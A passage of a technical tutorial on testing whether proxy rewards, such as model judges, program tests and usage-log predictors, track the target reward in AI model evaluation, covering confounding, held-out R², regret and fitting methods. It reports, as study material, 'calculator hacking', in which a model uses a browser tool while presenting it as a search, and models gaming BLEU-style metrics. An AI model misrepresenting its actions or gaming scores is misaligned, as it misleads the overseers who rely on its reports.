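# How to check whether a learned proxy reward tracks the target reward when evaluating AI models

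## What it means for a proxy reward to track a target reward

To evaluate an AI model, a researcher gives it tasks, collects its outputs and scores them. The *target reward* is the score the researcher cares about, such as an expert's judgement of a report or whether a software patch actually fixes the bug. A *proxy reward* is a score that is easier to obtain and is used in place of the target. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that score highly, but scoring an output is much the same task whether the score is used for training or evaluation. Gehrmann (2025) argues this at length in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, and also complains that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics rarely read each other's work, with citations between the fields making up under 10%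 of the total.

A proxy reward is worth using only if it tracks the target reward. "Tracks" can mean several things, and a proxy that is good in one sense can be useless in another.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

Target scores are expensive, mostly because they need skilled people. For *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work tasks in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own field. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the published results, they drew three outputs per model on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a working year of expert time, and the grading has to be repeated for every new model.

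Producing outputs costs much less than grading them with the target reward, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) starts from this imbalance. In its experiments, the target was only a grade from a language model, GPT-5, yet it still cost 16 times as much as the cheap score. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that take many actions in a row with tools. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) observes that people now run agents so often that nobody could grade every run by hand.

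The target reward can be hard to measure for reasons besides money. If the target is how satisfied users are, the cleanest way to measure it is to assign models to users at random and record their satisfaction scores, which gives *randomised labels*. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that such experiments stay small because they disrupt the service for the users involved. They built two benchmarks, one on summarising news articles and one on fixing software bugs, to study how far data that is easier to collect can make up for the shortage of randomised labels.

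### Automatic scores, cached outputs and baseline predictors

The most common stand-in is an automatic score, which a program computes from the output. Older scores, such as BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries), count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Gehrmann describes how models trained against such scores learned to write disfluent text that scored well.

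For code, the automatic score usually comes from program tests, and a patch counts as correct if it passes. These tests can reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the widely used benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct patches because they require details that aren't in the instructions. Others check so little that half-finished patches pass.

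Another proxy is a model judge, a second language model that reads the output and grades it. Judges need neither a reference text nor tests, which helps explain their popularity, but they tend to favour long, confident answers and their own outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a judge that agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts, and they still do not consider it a full substitute for experts. Gehrmann had several general-purpose models judge whether an article supported its summary. None exceeded a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, while a metric that other researchers had trained for the task reached 0.59. Two of these judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, so agreement among judges seems to be poor evidence of agreement with people.

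A *cached output* saves money at a different point. It is a stored response that the evaluator scores again instead of running the model afresh. The summarisation benchmark of Jin and Syrgkanis stores one summary for each pairing of 48 articles with 20 summarisation systems, 960 in all. Here the score can be exact and the stand-in is for the model's behaviour. Write $x$ for the task, $a$ for the model, $m$ for an output and $r^\star(x,m)$ for that output's expected target reward. The evaluator would like to know the average over all the outputs the model might give:

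$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim a(x)}\left[r^\star(x,m)\right]$$

The cache supplies only the *cached target*, the reward of the one output in storage:

$$q_{\text{cache}}(x,a) = r^\star\big(x,\, m_{\text{cache}}(x,a)\big)$$

A model that usually summarises well may have its one bad summary in the cache.

Companies also hold *usage logs*, records of outputs and ratings from users who chose their own model. An evaluator can use the log to fit a reward model that predicts ratings from the task and the output. This *baseline predictor* needs no new data, but it has the log's biases, since people who pick a given model differ from people who don't. Several of the methods that Jin and Syrgkanis compare therefore start with its predictions and correct them with a small set of randomised labels.

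### Four senses of "tracks"

A proxy reward can track a target reward in four senses. It can match the target's values, rank models in the same order, lead to the same choice of model, or keep doing one of these on models newer than the proxy. Perfectly matching values would guarantee the right order, and a perfect order would guarantee the right choice. Real proxies match the target only approximately, and approximately correct values do not guarantee the right order, nor does an approximately correct order guarantee the right choice. An evaluator therefore has to test for the sense of tracking that the evaluation needs.

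A proxy matches the target's levels if it gives each model the same score the target would, such as 60%. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows a clear mismatch in levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. The maintainers were strict and somewhat noisy, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. After METR adjusted for this, the test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR explicitly did not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

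To compare models, a proxy reward needs to rank them correctly, giving the better of two models, or of two outputs, the higher score. An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but an error that differs between models can. For example, Landesberg and Narayan describe a judge that overrates flattering answers, which may place a flattering model above a better one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes ranking accuracy as the main measure of reward models. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the output people preferred also gets the highest proxy score. It is appealing partly because people only need to pick the better output, not say how good it is.

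A proxy leads to the same choice as the target if both rank the same model first. The order of the other models doesn't matter to someone who will deploy only one. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for choosing an image-recognition model for a new task without using any images from that task. On a set of traffic signs, one method did better on both of the usual ranking scores, which look at the top five models, but a different method with worse ranking scores selected the best model.

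A proxy may also work on the models its builders had and fail on later ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a clear example. The target is how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center also built an automated judge and tuned it on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was 3.3% according to the human evaluators. The judge then overestimated the success rates of two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, where humans gave 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, where humans gave 8.33%. The judge's ranking of the models still stayed close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (a correlation computed on places in the ranking instead of scores). Proxies can fail in worse ways, including the "surrogate paradox", in which a change that raises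 the proxy lowers the target.

| Use of the benchmark | What the proxy has to match |
|---|---|
| Reporting a success rate, or checking a model against a fixed threshold | Levels |
| Publishing a leaderboard | Order |
| Choosing one model to deploy, or the best of several outputs | The choice |
| Scoring a new release with an existing grader | Whichever of these applies, on the new model |

The first row applies to a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Even a very accurate ranking will not help with that decision.

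### Correlation, held-out R² and recommendation regret

Three formulas put numbers on these ideas. Let $y_i$ be the target reward of output $i$ and $s_i$ its proxy reward, with bars for averages. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation between proxy and target scores ranges from −1 to 1. It stays the same if an evaluator doubles every proxy score or adds 0.2 to each, so it doesn't measure whether the two sets of scores are at the same level.

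For *held-out R²*, the evaluator first uses some of the labelled outputs to learn a prediction $\hat y_i$ of the target from the proxy, or from whatever cheap measurements make up the proxy. The test then uses outputs that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time. Negative values mean they are worse than guessing the average, which occurs on held-out data. Unlike correlation, this measure penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

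*Recommendation regret* looks at the decision. For each task $x$, let $\hat a(x)$ be the model with the highest proxy estimate. Over $N$ held-out tasks, Jin and Syrgkanis define

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[\max_a q(x,a) - q\big(x,\hat a(x)\big)\right]$$

and in their two real-task benchmarks they put $q_{\text{cache}}$ in place of $q$. Regret comes in the target's own units, so a regret of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that following the proxy costs five points out of a hundred. Kwon and colleagues use the same gap for a single choice, under the name "simple regret".

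### A worked example with four outputs

Suppose that four models each produce one output for the same task.

| Output | Target reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The proxy and target rewards both average 0.475. Their correlation is 0.89, and its square, 0.79, is the R² of the best straight line through these four points. (Using the proxy scores directly as predictions gives 0.78.) The proxy puts five of the six pairs in the right order. Many evaluators would be happy with these results, but choosing the output with the highest proxy score loses 0.30 in target reward. The proxy reverses the top two outputs, scoring output 2, which is worth 0.60, above output 1, which is worth 0.90.

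A proxy can also have zero regret and still do badly on other measures. Scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 are each half the target, so the correlation is 1 and the regret is zero, but every score is too low and the R² of the raw scores is only 0.14. Scores of 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 have a correlation of just 0.26 with the target and put half the pairs in the wrong order. The regret is still zero because output 1 has the highest score. On a single task that could easily be luck, which is a good reason to average regret over many tasks.

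The same gap appears in real data. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used a model judge to choose the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which Landesberg says is about the level at which teams often assume a judge is safe to use. Its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over picking at random, while the proxy in the four-output example would capture 29%. Landesberg acknowledges that an overall correlation can still be the right measure for someone who only wants to compare models across many prompts.

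### The order of the checks

An evaluator who wants to rely on a proxy can test it in six steps, each of which builds on the ones before.

1. Collect target labels. Every later step compares the proxy with target scores, and some of those scores have to stay out of the fitting.
2. Measure the fit with held-out R². A poor result here is a reason to look for better features or more labels before going on.
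3. Sweep the target. An R² belongs to one definition of the target, and definitions are open to argument. How much should a small, tidy patch count for if it doesn't fix the bug?
4. Test the choices, with recommendation regret.
5. Test new models, using fresh target labels for each.
6. Test under selection pressure, that is, on outputs that somebody has picked, or trained a model to produce, because the proxy scores them highly. A good correlation on ordinary outputs does not settle this. As Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, explain, two proxies can have similar correlations with human ratings and still bring different gains once selection favours the high scorers.

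## Collecting target labels and fitting the proxy

An evaluator cannot test a proxy using only the ratings in an existing usage log, even if there are many thousands of them, because the users who gave those ratings also chose which model to use. The evaluator still needs to collect target labels.

### Why ratings in a usage log mislead

Suppose a service has two equally common types of user. Generous users rate every output 0.8, whichever model wrote it, and strict users rate every output 0.4. Any model would average 0.60 if everyone used it. But 90% of model A's users are generous, against 10% of model B's, so the log averages are

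$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76 \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.44$$

The log shows a gap of 32 points between two equally good models. A million more rows would only make the same wrong averages more precise. The gap could also hide a real advantage for B. If every user rated B's outputs 0.1 higher, B would be the better model, but its log average would rise only to 0.54, still below A's.

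This problem is called confounding. Something the log does not record (here, generosity) affects both which model people choose and how they rate it. Jin and Syrgkanis give more realistic examples. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate that model's summaries more favourably. In coding, a repository's difficulty may affect both which assistant a developer calls and whether the patch works.

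Testing proxies on this log can favor the wrong one. One proxy correctly predicts 0.60 for every output, while another incorrectly predicts 0.76 for A's outputs and 0.44 for B's. On held-out rows, the correct proxy gets an R² of 0 and the incorrect one gets 0.64. Holding out data doesn't prevent this because the held-out rows have the same bias as the rest of the log.

The evaluator also can't detect the bias by studying the log more closely, because the same log would arise if all users were alike and model A really did please them nine times in ten. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) points out that nobody can prove from observational data alone that it has no hidden confounding. Recording more about each user helps only if the recorded traits include the confounders.

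Logs are also biased because most users never leave a rating, and those who do are often annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The raw average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction, which groups conversations by topic and reweights the groups, reduced the error to 4 to 13 points. It needed rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, because a bad model can produce the same counts as a good model whose happy users stay silent. Without those figures, every version they tried missed by 22 to 33 points.

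### Three sources of data

Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with two other sources.

- The usage log (OBS) is large. Each row has a prompt, the model the user chose, the output and the rating, and sometimes extra labels such as other feedback on the output.
- The randomised experiment (EXP) is small. Its rows look the same, except that a random draw picked the model.
- The simulator (SIM) runs any model on a stored prompt and returns an output. It gives no ratings.

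The division of labour is that the simulator shows what a model would write, and the experiment shows how good it is.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using this kind of replay to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and generated a new one with the unreleased model. Graders built on GPT-5 scored the responses, and the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. That is a good result for replay, but it compares the graders' verdicts before release with the same graders' verdicts afterwards. Checking whether the graders agree with people requires target labels.

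The causal graph behind the three-source design has five variables: the prompt $X$, the user's unrecorded traits $U$, the model $A$, the output $M$ and the rating $Y$. Leaving out the prompt, which can affect all the others, the arrows are

$$U \to A \to M \to Y, \qquad U \to Y$$

The arrow from $U$ to $A$ causes the problem in the log, and randomisation removes that arrow. The graph also has no arrow from $U$ to $M$, so the user influences the output only through the prompt and the choice of model. It has no arrow directly from $A$ to $Y$, so the model influences the rating only through its output. This last assumption would be false if users could see the model's name or had to wait longer for one model than another, which is a good reason to hide the name and any difference in waiting time from the people who supply target labels.

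### Theorem 1 and its proof

A model's value on a prompt, $q(x,a)$, depends on the expected target reward $r^\star(x,m)$ of each output, so the evaluator needs a way to obtain $r^\star$. Jin and Syrgkanis define it as the average rating in the experiment:

$$r^\star(x,m) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X=x,\ M=m,\ \text{EXP}\,]$$

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this, together with replay, yields the causal value of each model, meaning the rating it would get if users had it assigned to them:

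$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\left[r^\star(x,M)\right], \qquad \mu(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[q(X,a)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of replayed outputs and $\mu(a)$ is the model's average value over all prompts. The theorem needs the graph and five assumptions.

- A1: In the experiment, chance alone decides which model answers, so the choice has nothing to do with the user.
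- A2: Replayed outputs have the same distribution as the outputs the model would give in real use, and the experiment could have produced any of them too.
- A3: The rating means the same thing everywhere. Given the prompt, the output and the user, the distribution of ratings is the same in the log, in the experiment and in use.
- A4: Two different users who send the same prompt to the same model face the same distribution of outputs.
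- A5: The experiment's prompts come from the population of prompts that the evaluator cares about.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By A1 the model is unrelated to the user, and by A4 the output is too, once the prompt and model are fixed. Together these mean that within the experiment, for a given prompt, neither the model nor the output carries any information about the user. In the two-type example, an output in A's recognisable style comes with a generous rater nine times in ten in the log, but only half the time in the experiment. So the experiment's average for that output is 0.60, as it should be.
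2. By A3, users would rate an output the same way outside the experiment. The scoring rule $r^\star$ therefore also applies when somebody assigns model $a$ to everyone.
3. By A2, the simulator supplies the outputs that model $a$ would then produce. Averaging $r^\star$ over them gives $q(x,a)$.
4. By A5, averaging $q(x,a)$ over the experiment's prompts gives $\mu(a)$.

The formula does not use the log, so the result holds however badly confounded the log is. The theorem treats $r^\star$ as known for every output, as if the experiment were infinitely large, but a real experiment might have 20 or 200 labels. An evaluator therefore has to estimate $r^\star$ by fitting a model to the available labels, and that fitted model is the proxy. The log's only use is that it may improve this fit.

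### Where the assumptions fail

Random assignment is easy to set up, but if people who dislike their assigned model switch away or stop rating, the remaining ratings again come from a selected group. Paying a fixed panel to rate every output avoids this, though the panel may not share the users' tastes.

Replay fails when the model depends on things nobody stored. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's forecasts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report one forecast that was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment, which left the replay environment as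 the only possible source of error. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Tools are the hard part because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the repository as it was at the time, and a database of past tool calls, a discriminator could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

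A2 also requires that the experiment could have produced any output that replay produces. The theorem doesn't cover a model that was not in the experiment, or one that writes in a way none of the tested models did. The proxy will still score such a model's outputs, but only by extrapolation.

Kallus and colleagues mention that A3 can fail if people react differently because they know they are in a study. In AI evaluation, a more ordinary failure is that the log and the experiment record different things. If the log has thumbs-up clicks and the experiment has expert grades, the clicks are at best a feature for predicting the target.

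Multi-turn use violates A4. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on who the user is as well as on the first answer. An experienced programmer will steer a coding assistant away from a bad plan, so the final patch and its rating reflect the programmer's skill. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to single responses for this reason. A single response can also violate A4 if the assistant has a memory of past chats, unless the evaluator stores that memory as part of the prompt.

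Williams and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the conversation so far as a fixed part of the prompt and replaying only the next response. This is reasonable if the target is the quality of the next response, and in preliminary tests they found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. It does not help an evaluator who wants to know whether the whole conversation solved the user's problem.

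A5 fails when the prompts change, and a new model can cause that because people bring harder problems to a more capable model. In a comparison by OpenAI, the average forecast error was a factor of 1.75 with prompts from its own recent traffic and 2.44 with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. If only A5 fails, the values for the prompts the experiment covered are still valid, but the evaluator has to reweight them before reporting an average.

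### What a single stored output hides

The theorem is about the true average, $q(x,a)$. Jin and Syrgkanis say this average remains unobserved in both of their real-task benchmarks, which use the cached target instead. How much does this substitution matter?

An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports a model scoring 0.80 on one run of an expense task and 0.10 on another. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times with identical settings. Of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so a stable average is weak evidence that the result on any one task would repeat.

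In the largest study of the question, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three models in two agent frameworks at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

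Suppose model A has a 60% chance of fixing the bug on each task and model B has a 50% chance. If a cache stores one patch from each model per task, only A's patch works on 30% of tasks, only B's works on 20%, and the two tie on the remaining half. An evaluator learns very little from such a cache about which model is better on a particular task, though A's lead will probably show over several hundred tasks.

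Regret against a cached target can also mislead. If 20 models each have a 50% chance of success on every task, they are equally good, and the true regret of choosing any of them is zero. But on each task, at least one of the 20 stored outputs has almost certainly succeeded, so the best cached reward is nearly always 1. Even an evaluator who knew every model's true success rate would therefore have a cached regret of about 0.50. A proxy that reads the stored outputs can get a lower cached regret by spotting which ones succeeded, which is useful for choosing among finished outputs but doesn't show which model to deploy.

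Should an evaluator then pay for several outputs per prompt? Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated answers shrinks it toward zero. Repeated answers don't reduce data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. When Wang compared models question by question, prediction variance was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant when the analysis ignored the pairing of questions. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

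Those gains assume a fixed set of prompts. If prompts are plentiful and target labels are the main expense, labeling a new prompt improves the estimate of a model's average more than labeling an old one again, because the new prompt reduces both kinds of variance. Repeat labels are worthwhile when prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator needs to know which model is best for each prompt and not just overall.

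### Splitting the data by prompt

How the evaluator sets labels aside for testing matters more than it might seem.

The summarisation benchmark has 48 articles and 20 summarisation systems. Each repetition of the experiment uses about 38 articles for training and about 10 for testing. The 38 training articles have only 760 stored summaries, but Jin and Syrgkanis draw logs of up to 20,000 rows from them, so in the largest logs each summary appears about 26 times on average. If they had split rows at random instead of articles, nearly every summary in the test set would also have been in the training set, and a model that had only memorised the ratings would have scored very well on the test.

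Removing duplicate rows would not be enough, because the 20 summaries of one article share that article's difficulty. A proxy trained on 16 of them can learn roughly how the other four will score, but in real use it will meet articles it has never seen. Keeping all rows for a prompt on the same side of the split prevents both this problem and duplicates across the split. The disadvantage is that the test set is effectively ten articles, not 200 summaries. Jin and Syrgkanis warn that the regret from any single split is noisy, and they average over 30 repetitions.

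### Six ways to fit the proxy

Randomised labels are unbiased but scarce, while the more plentiful log ratings are biased. Any method of fitting the proxy therefore has to trade off bias against variance, which comes from chance differences between samples. For an estimate of a single number, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the bias.

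The six methods that Jin and Syrgkanis compare differ in how much they rely on the log. All are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, and all clip their predictions to between 0 and 1. In the formulas, $z$ is a prompt-output pair, $\varphi(z)$ is a long list of text features, and $\psi(z)$ is a short list of auxiliary features, such as the size of a patch. $f_{\text{OBS}}$ is the baseline predictor, $w$ and $\theta$ are fitted weights, and $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants.

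| Method | What it takes from the log | Predicted reward, before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Nothing | $w_{\text{EXP}}^\top \varphi(z) + b_{\text{EXP}}$ |
| OBS-Only | Everything (it uses no randomised labels) | $f_{\text{OBS}}(z) = w_{\text{OBS}}^\top \varphi(z) + b_{\text{OBS}}$ |
| Representation-EXP | The auxiliary features | $w_\psi^\top \psi(z) + b_\psi$ |
| Grounded | The baseline predictor and the auxiliary features | $f_{\text{OBS}}(z) - \alpha\left(\theta^\top B(\psi(z)) + c\right)$ |
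| CVCI | The ratings, with weight $\lambda$ | $w_\lambda^\top \varphi(z) + b_\lambda$ |
| CVCI-Residual | The baseline predictor, the auxiliary features, and the ratings with weight $\lambda$ | $f_{\text{OBS}}(z) + w_{\text{res}}^\top \psi(z) + b_{\text{res}}$ |

EXP-Only is the cautious choice because it has no confounding bias, but its variance is high. Jin and Syrgkanis's controlled simulation has 262,144 text features and at most 100 randomised labels. The penalty keeps the weights from growing too large, but the fit still depends heavily on which labels were drawn.

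OBS-Only, by contrast, gives a stable fit with 20,000 ratings but reproduces whatever bias the log has. In the two-type example, it would score A's outputs near 0.76 and B's near 0.44 if the text features can distinguish the two models' styles.

Representation-EXP keeps the randomised labels but fits the proxy on a short list of features. The list has 20 features in the simulation, which makes the fit much less prone to chance errors. The method does not use logged ratings of the target, and its remaining bias comes from information the list omits. If the list includes a patch's size but nothing that indicates whether the patch works, the proxy cannot learn to recognise a working patch, however many labels are collected.

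The Grounded method comes from Kallus and colleagues, who wanted to estimate the effects of medical and educational treatments from records. In their example, "dutiful" patients look after themselves and seek treatment, while "negligent" patients do neither. Dutiful patients would be healthier even without treatment, so the records make the treatment look more effective than it is. The method first fits a model to the records, then uses a small experiment to measure the model's error and learn a simple correction. This works if the bias has a simple shape, even when the true effect is complicated.

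In the two-type example, the correction would subtract 0.16 from outputs in A's style and add 0.16 to outputs in B's. Ten or twenty randomised labels could be enough to roughly estimate these two numbers. Jin and Syrgkanis learn the correction from the auxiliary features, sometimes adding their squares (the $B$ in the formula), and multiply it by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They include $\alpha$ because a noisy estimate of the correction can do worse than the baseline on average, although a perfect estimate never does. Grounded also fails if the bias depends on something the auxiliary features omit.

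CVCI stands for cross-validated causal inference, and Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. The simplest version estimates one average by mixing the experiment's average with the log's:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar Y_{\text{EXP}} + \lambda\,\bar Y_{\text{OBS}}$$

If the experiment's average has variance $v$ and the log's average has bias $\beta$ and negligible variance, the squared error is smallest at $\lambda = v/(v+\beta^2)$. Suppose model A has ten randomised labels, and ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 are equally likely. One rating then has variance 0.04, and the average of ten has variance 0.004. If the log's bias is 0.16, the best weight is 0.14, and mixing lowers the typical error only from 0.063 to 0.059. If the bias were just 0.02, the best weight would be 0.91 and the typical error would fall to 0.019.

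Nobody knows the bias in advance, so CVCI chooses $\lambda$ by testing candidate values on held-out parts of the experiment. Yang and colleagues tested it on a much-studied dataset about a job-training programme. The experiment's 260 untrained participants earned $4,600 on average, while 2,490 people in an outside comparison group earned $21,600. When they used raw averages, CVCI set $\lambda$ at or near 0, giving the outside group little or no weight. When they adjusted for the recorded differences between the groups, the average $\lambda$ rose to 0.77.

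Jin and Syrgkanis apply the same idea to a whole regression. They choose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{n_{\text{EXP}}}\sum_{\text{EXP}}\left(Y - w^\top\varphi(z) - b\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n_{\text{OBS}}}\sum_{\text{OBS}}\left(Y - w^\top\varphi(z) - b\right)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives EXP-Only, and $\lambda = 1$ gives OBS-Only. Dividing each sum by its number of rows prevents a log of 20,000 ratings from dominating an experiment of 20.

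CVCI-Residual combines the two ideas. It starts from the baseline predictor, as Grounded does, and fits the errors $Y - f_{\text{OBS}}(z)$ on the auxiliary features, using both sources with weight $\lambda$. Since the baseline already fits the log, its errors there average roughly zero, so including the log mostly pulls the correction towards zero. The method suits a log that captures the complicated part of the target and leaves only a simple error, because a handful of auxiliary features cannot correct a complicated one.

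None of the six was best throughout Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmarks. Bias alone is also not a reason to discard a baseline predictor. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for normally distributed rewards, predicted rewards make the search for the best option more efficient if they correlate with the true rewards, however biased they are and even if they rank the options in the wrong order. This requires the evaluator to have both the predicted and the true reward for the same cases, so that the bias can cancel out. In practice, this means running the proxy on every output that receives a target label, which costs almost nothing.

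### Tuning by holding out whole models

Three of the methods have settings to choose, mainly the correction strength $\alpha$ and the mixing weight $\lambda$. Jin and Syrgkanis hold out the randomised labels for whole models, rather than a random subset of the labels, and pick the settings that give the best predictions of the held-out labels.

They divide the models that appear in the experiment into groups. For each group in turn, they fit the proxy with the entire log and the randomised labels of all the other models, and then predict the outputs of the held-out models. For each held-out model $a$ they compare the average prediction $\bar{\hat r}_\eta(a)$ with the average label $\bar Y(a)$, where $\eta$ stands for the candidate settings:

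$$\mathcal{L}(\eta) = \sum_{a\ \text{held out}} \omega_a \left(\bar{\hat r}_\eta(a) - \bar Y(a)\right)^2$$

The weights $\omega_a$ are proportional to the number of labels each model has. The final fit uses all the data and the settings that gave the lowest average loss over all the groups.

The two-type example shows why this is sensible. Suppose the correction can only be a constant. Learned from A's labels alone, it would subtract 0.16. Applied to B, it would lower a score of 0.44 to 0.28, when the right answer is 0.60. Holding out B reveals this error, and the tuning sets $\alpha$ to zero. A correction is kept only if what it learned from some models also helps with others, which a comparison between models requires.

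With 20 randomised labels spread over 20 models, each model's average rests on about one label, so the choice of settings is noisy. If too few models appear in the experiment, Jin and Syrgkanis fall back on holding out individual labels. The loss also compares averages, so a proxy that overrates half of a model's outputs and underrates the other half by the same amount gets a perfect score. Finally, the held-out models aren't a true stand-in for a newly released model, because their outputs and ratings stay in the log throughout, whereas a new model has no rows there.

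## Measuring fit on held-out data: a summarisation benchmark

Held-out R² measures how well a fitted proxy predicts target scores on prompts not used to fit it. Some of the R² values in Jin and Syrgkanis's summarisation benchmark mean less than they seem to. The benchmark is useful for learning to interpret R² because it reports the measure for two definitions of the target reward on the same stored outputs, alongside the regret of the resulting choices.

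### The articles, the systems and the judge

Jin and Syrgkanis chose the benchmark's 48 relatively difficult articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories. Sixteen of the 20 systems prompt one of two Gemma 3 language models, and the other four are extractive baselines, which copy sentences from the article.

A model judge gave every summary four whole-number scores from 0 to 5. Faithfulness measures whether the article supports the summary's claims, coverage measures whether the summary includes the article's main points, and clarity measures how well it reads. The conciseness score is lower for summaries that are padded or too short to be useful. Dividing the four scores by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. The judge also counted unsupported claims.

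The ratings come from four simulated user types, not human readers, and each type has its own weights on the four scores. To build a usage log, Jin and Syrgkanis draw a user type at random and simulate its choice of system. The choice probabilities depend on the article and, to an adjustable degree, on the user type. For the randomised labels, every system is equally likely to be chosen. They tried six strengths of the user type's influence on the choice, logs of 2,000 and 20,000 rows, 20 and 200 randomised labels, and two targets, which makes 48 settings. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds and tested on about ten articles per run.

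### A smooth target and a sharpened target

Write $s_k(x,a)$ for rubric score $k$ of system $a$'s summary of article $x$, and $w_{\tau k}$ for the weight that user type $\tau$ gives it. The smooth target is a weighted sum of the scores, averaged over the four types:

$$q_{\text{smooth}}(x,a) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_{\tau k}\, s_k(x,a)$$

The sharpened target describes users who care about one thing and are satisfied only if it is nearly perfect. It raises the weights to the 16th power and rescales them to sum to 1, then subtracts a small penalty for the number of unsupported claims, $v(x,a)$:

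$$\ell_\tau(x,a) = \frac{\sum_k w_{\tau k}^{16}\, s_k(x,a)}{\sum_k w_{\tau k}^{16}} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{v(x,a)}{20}$$

After clipping $\ell_\tau$ to between 0 and 1, a steep S-shaped curve turns it into something close to a pass or fail, with the threshold at 0.9:

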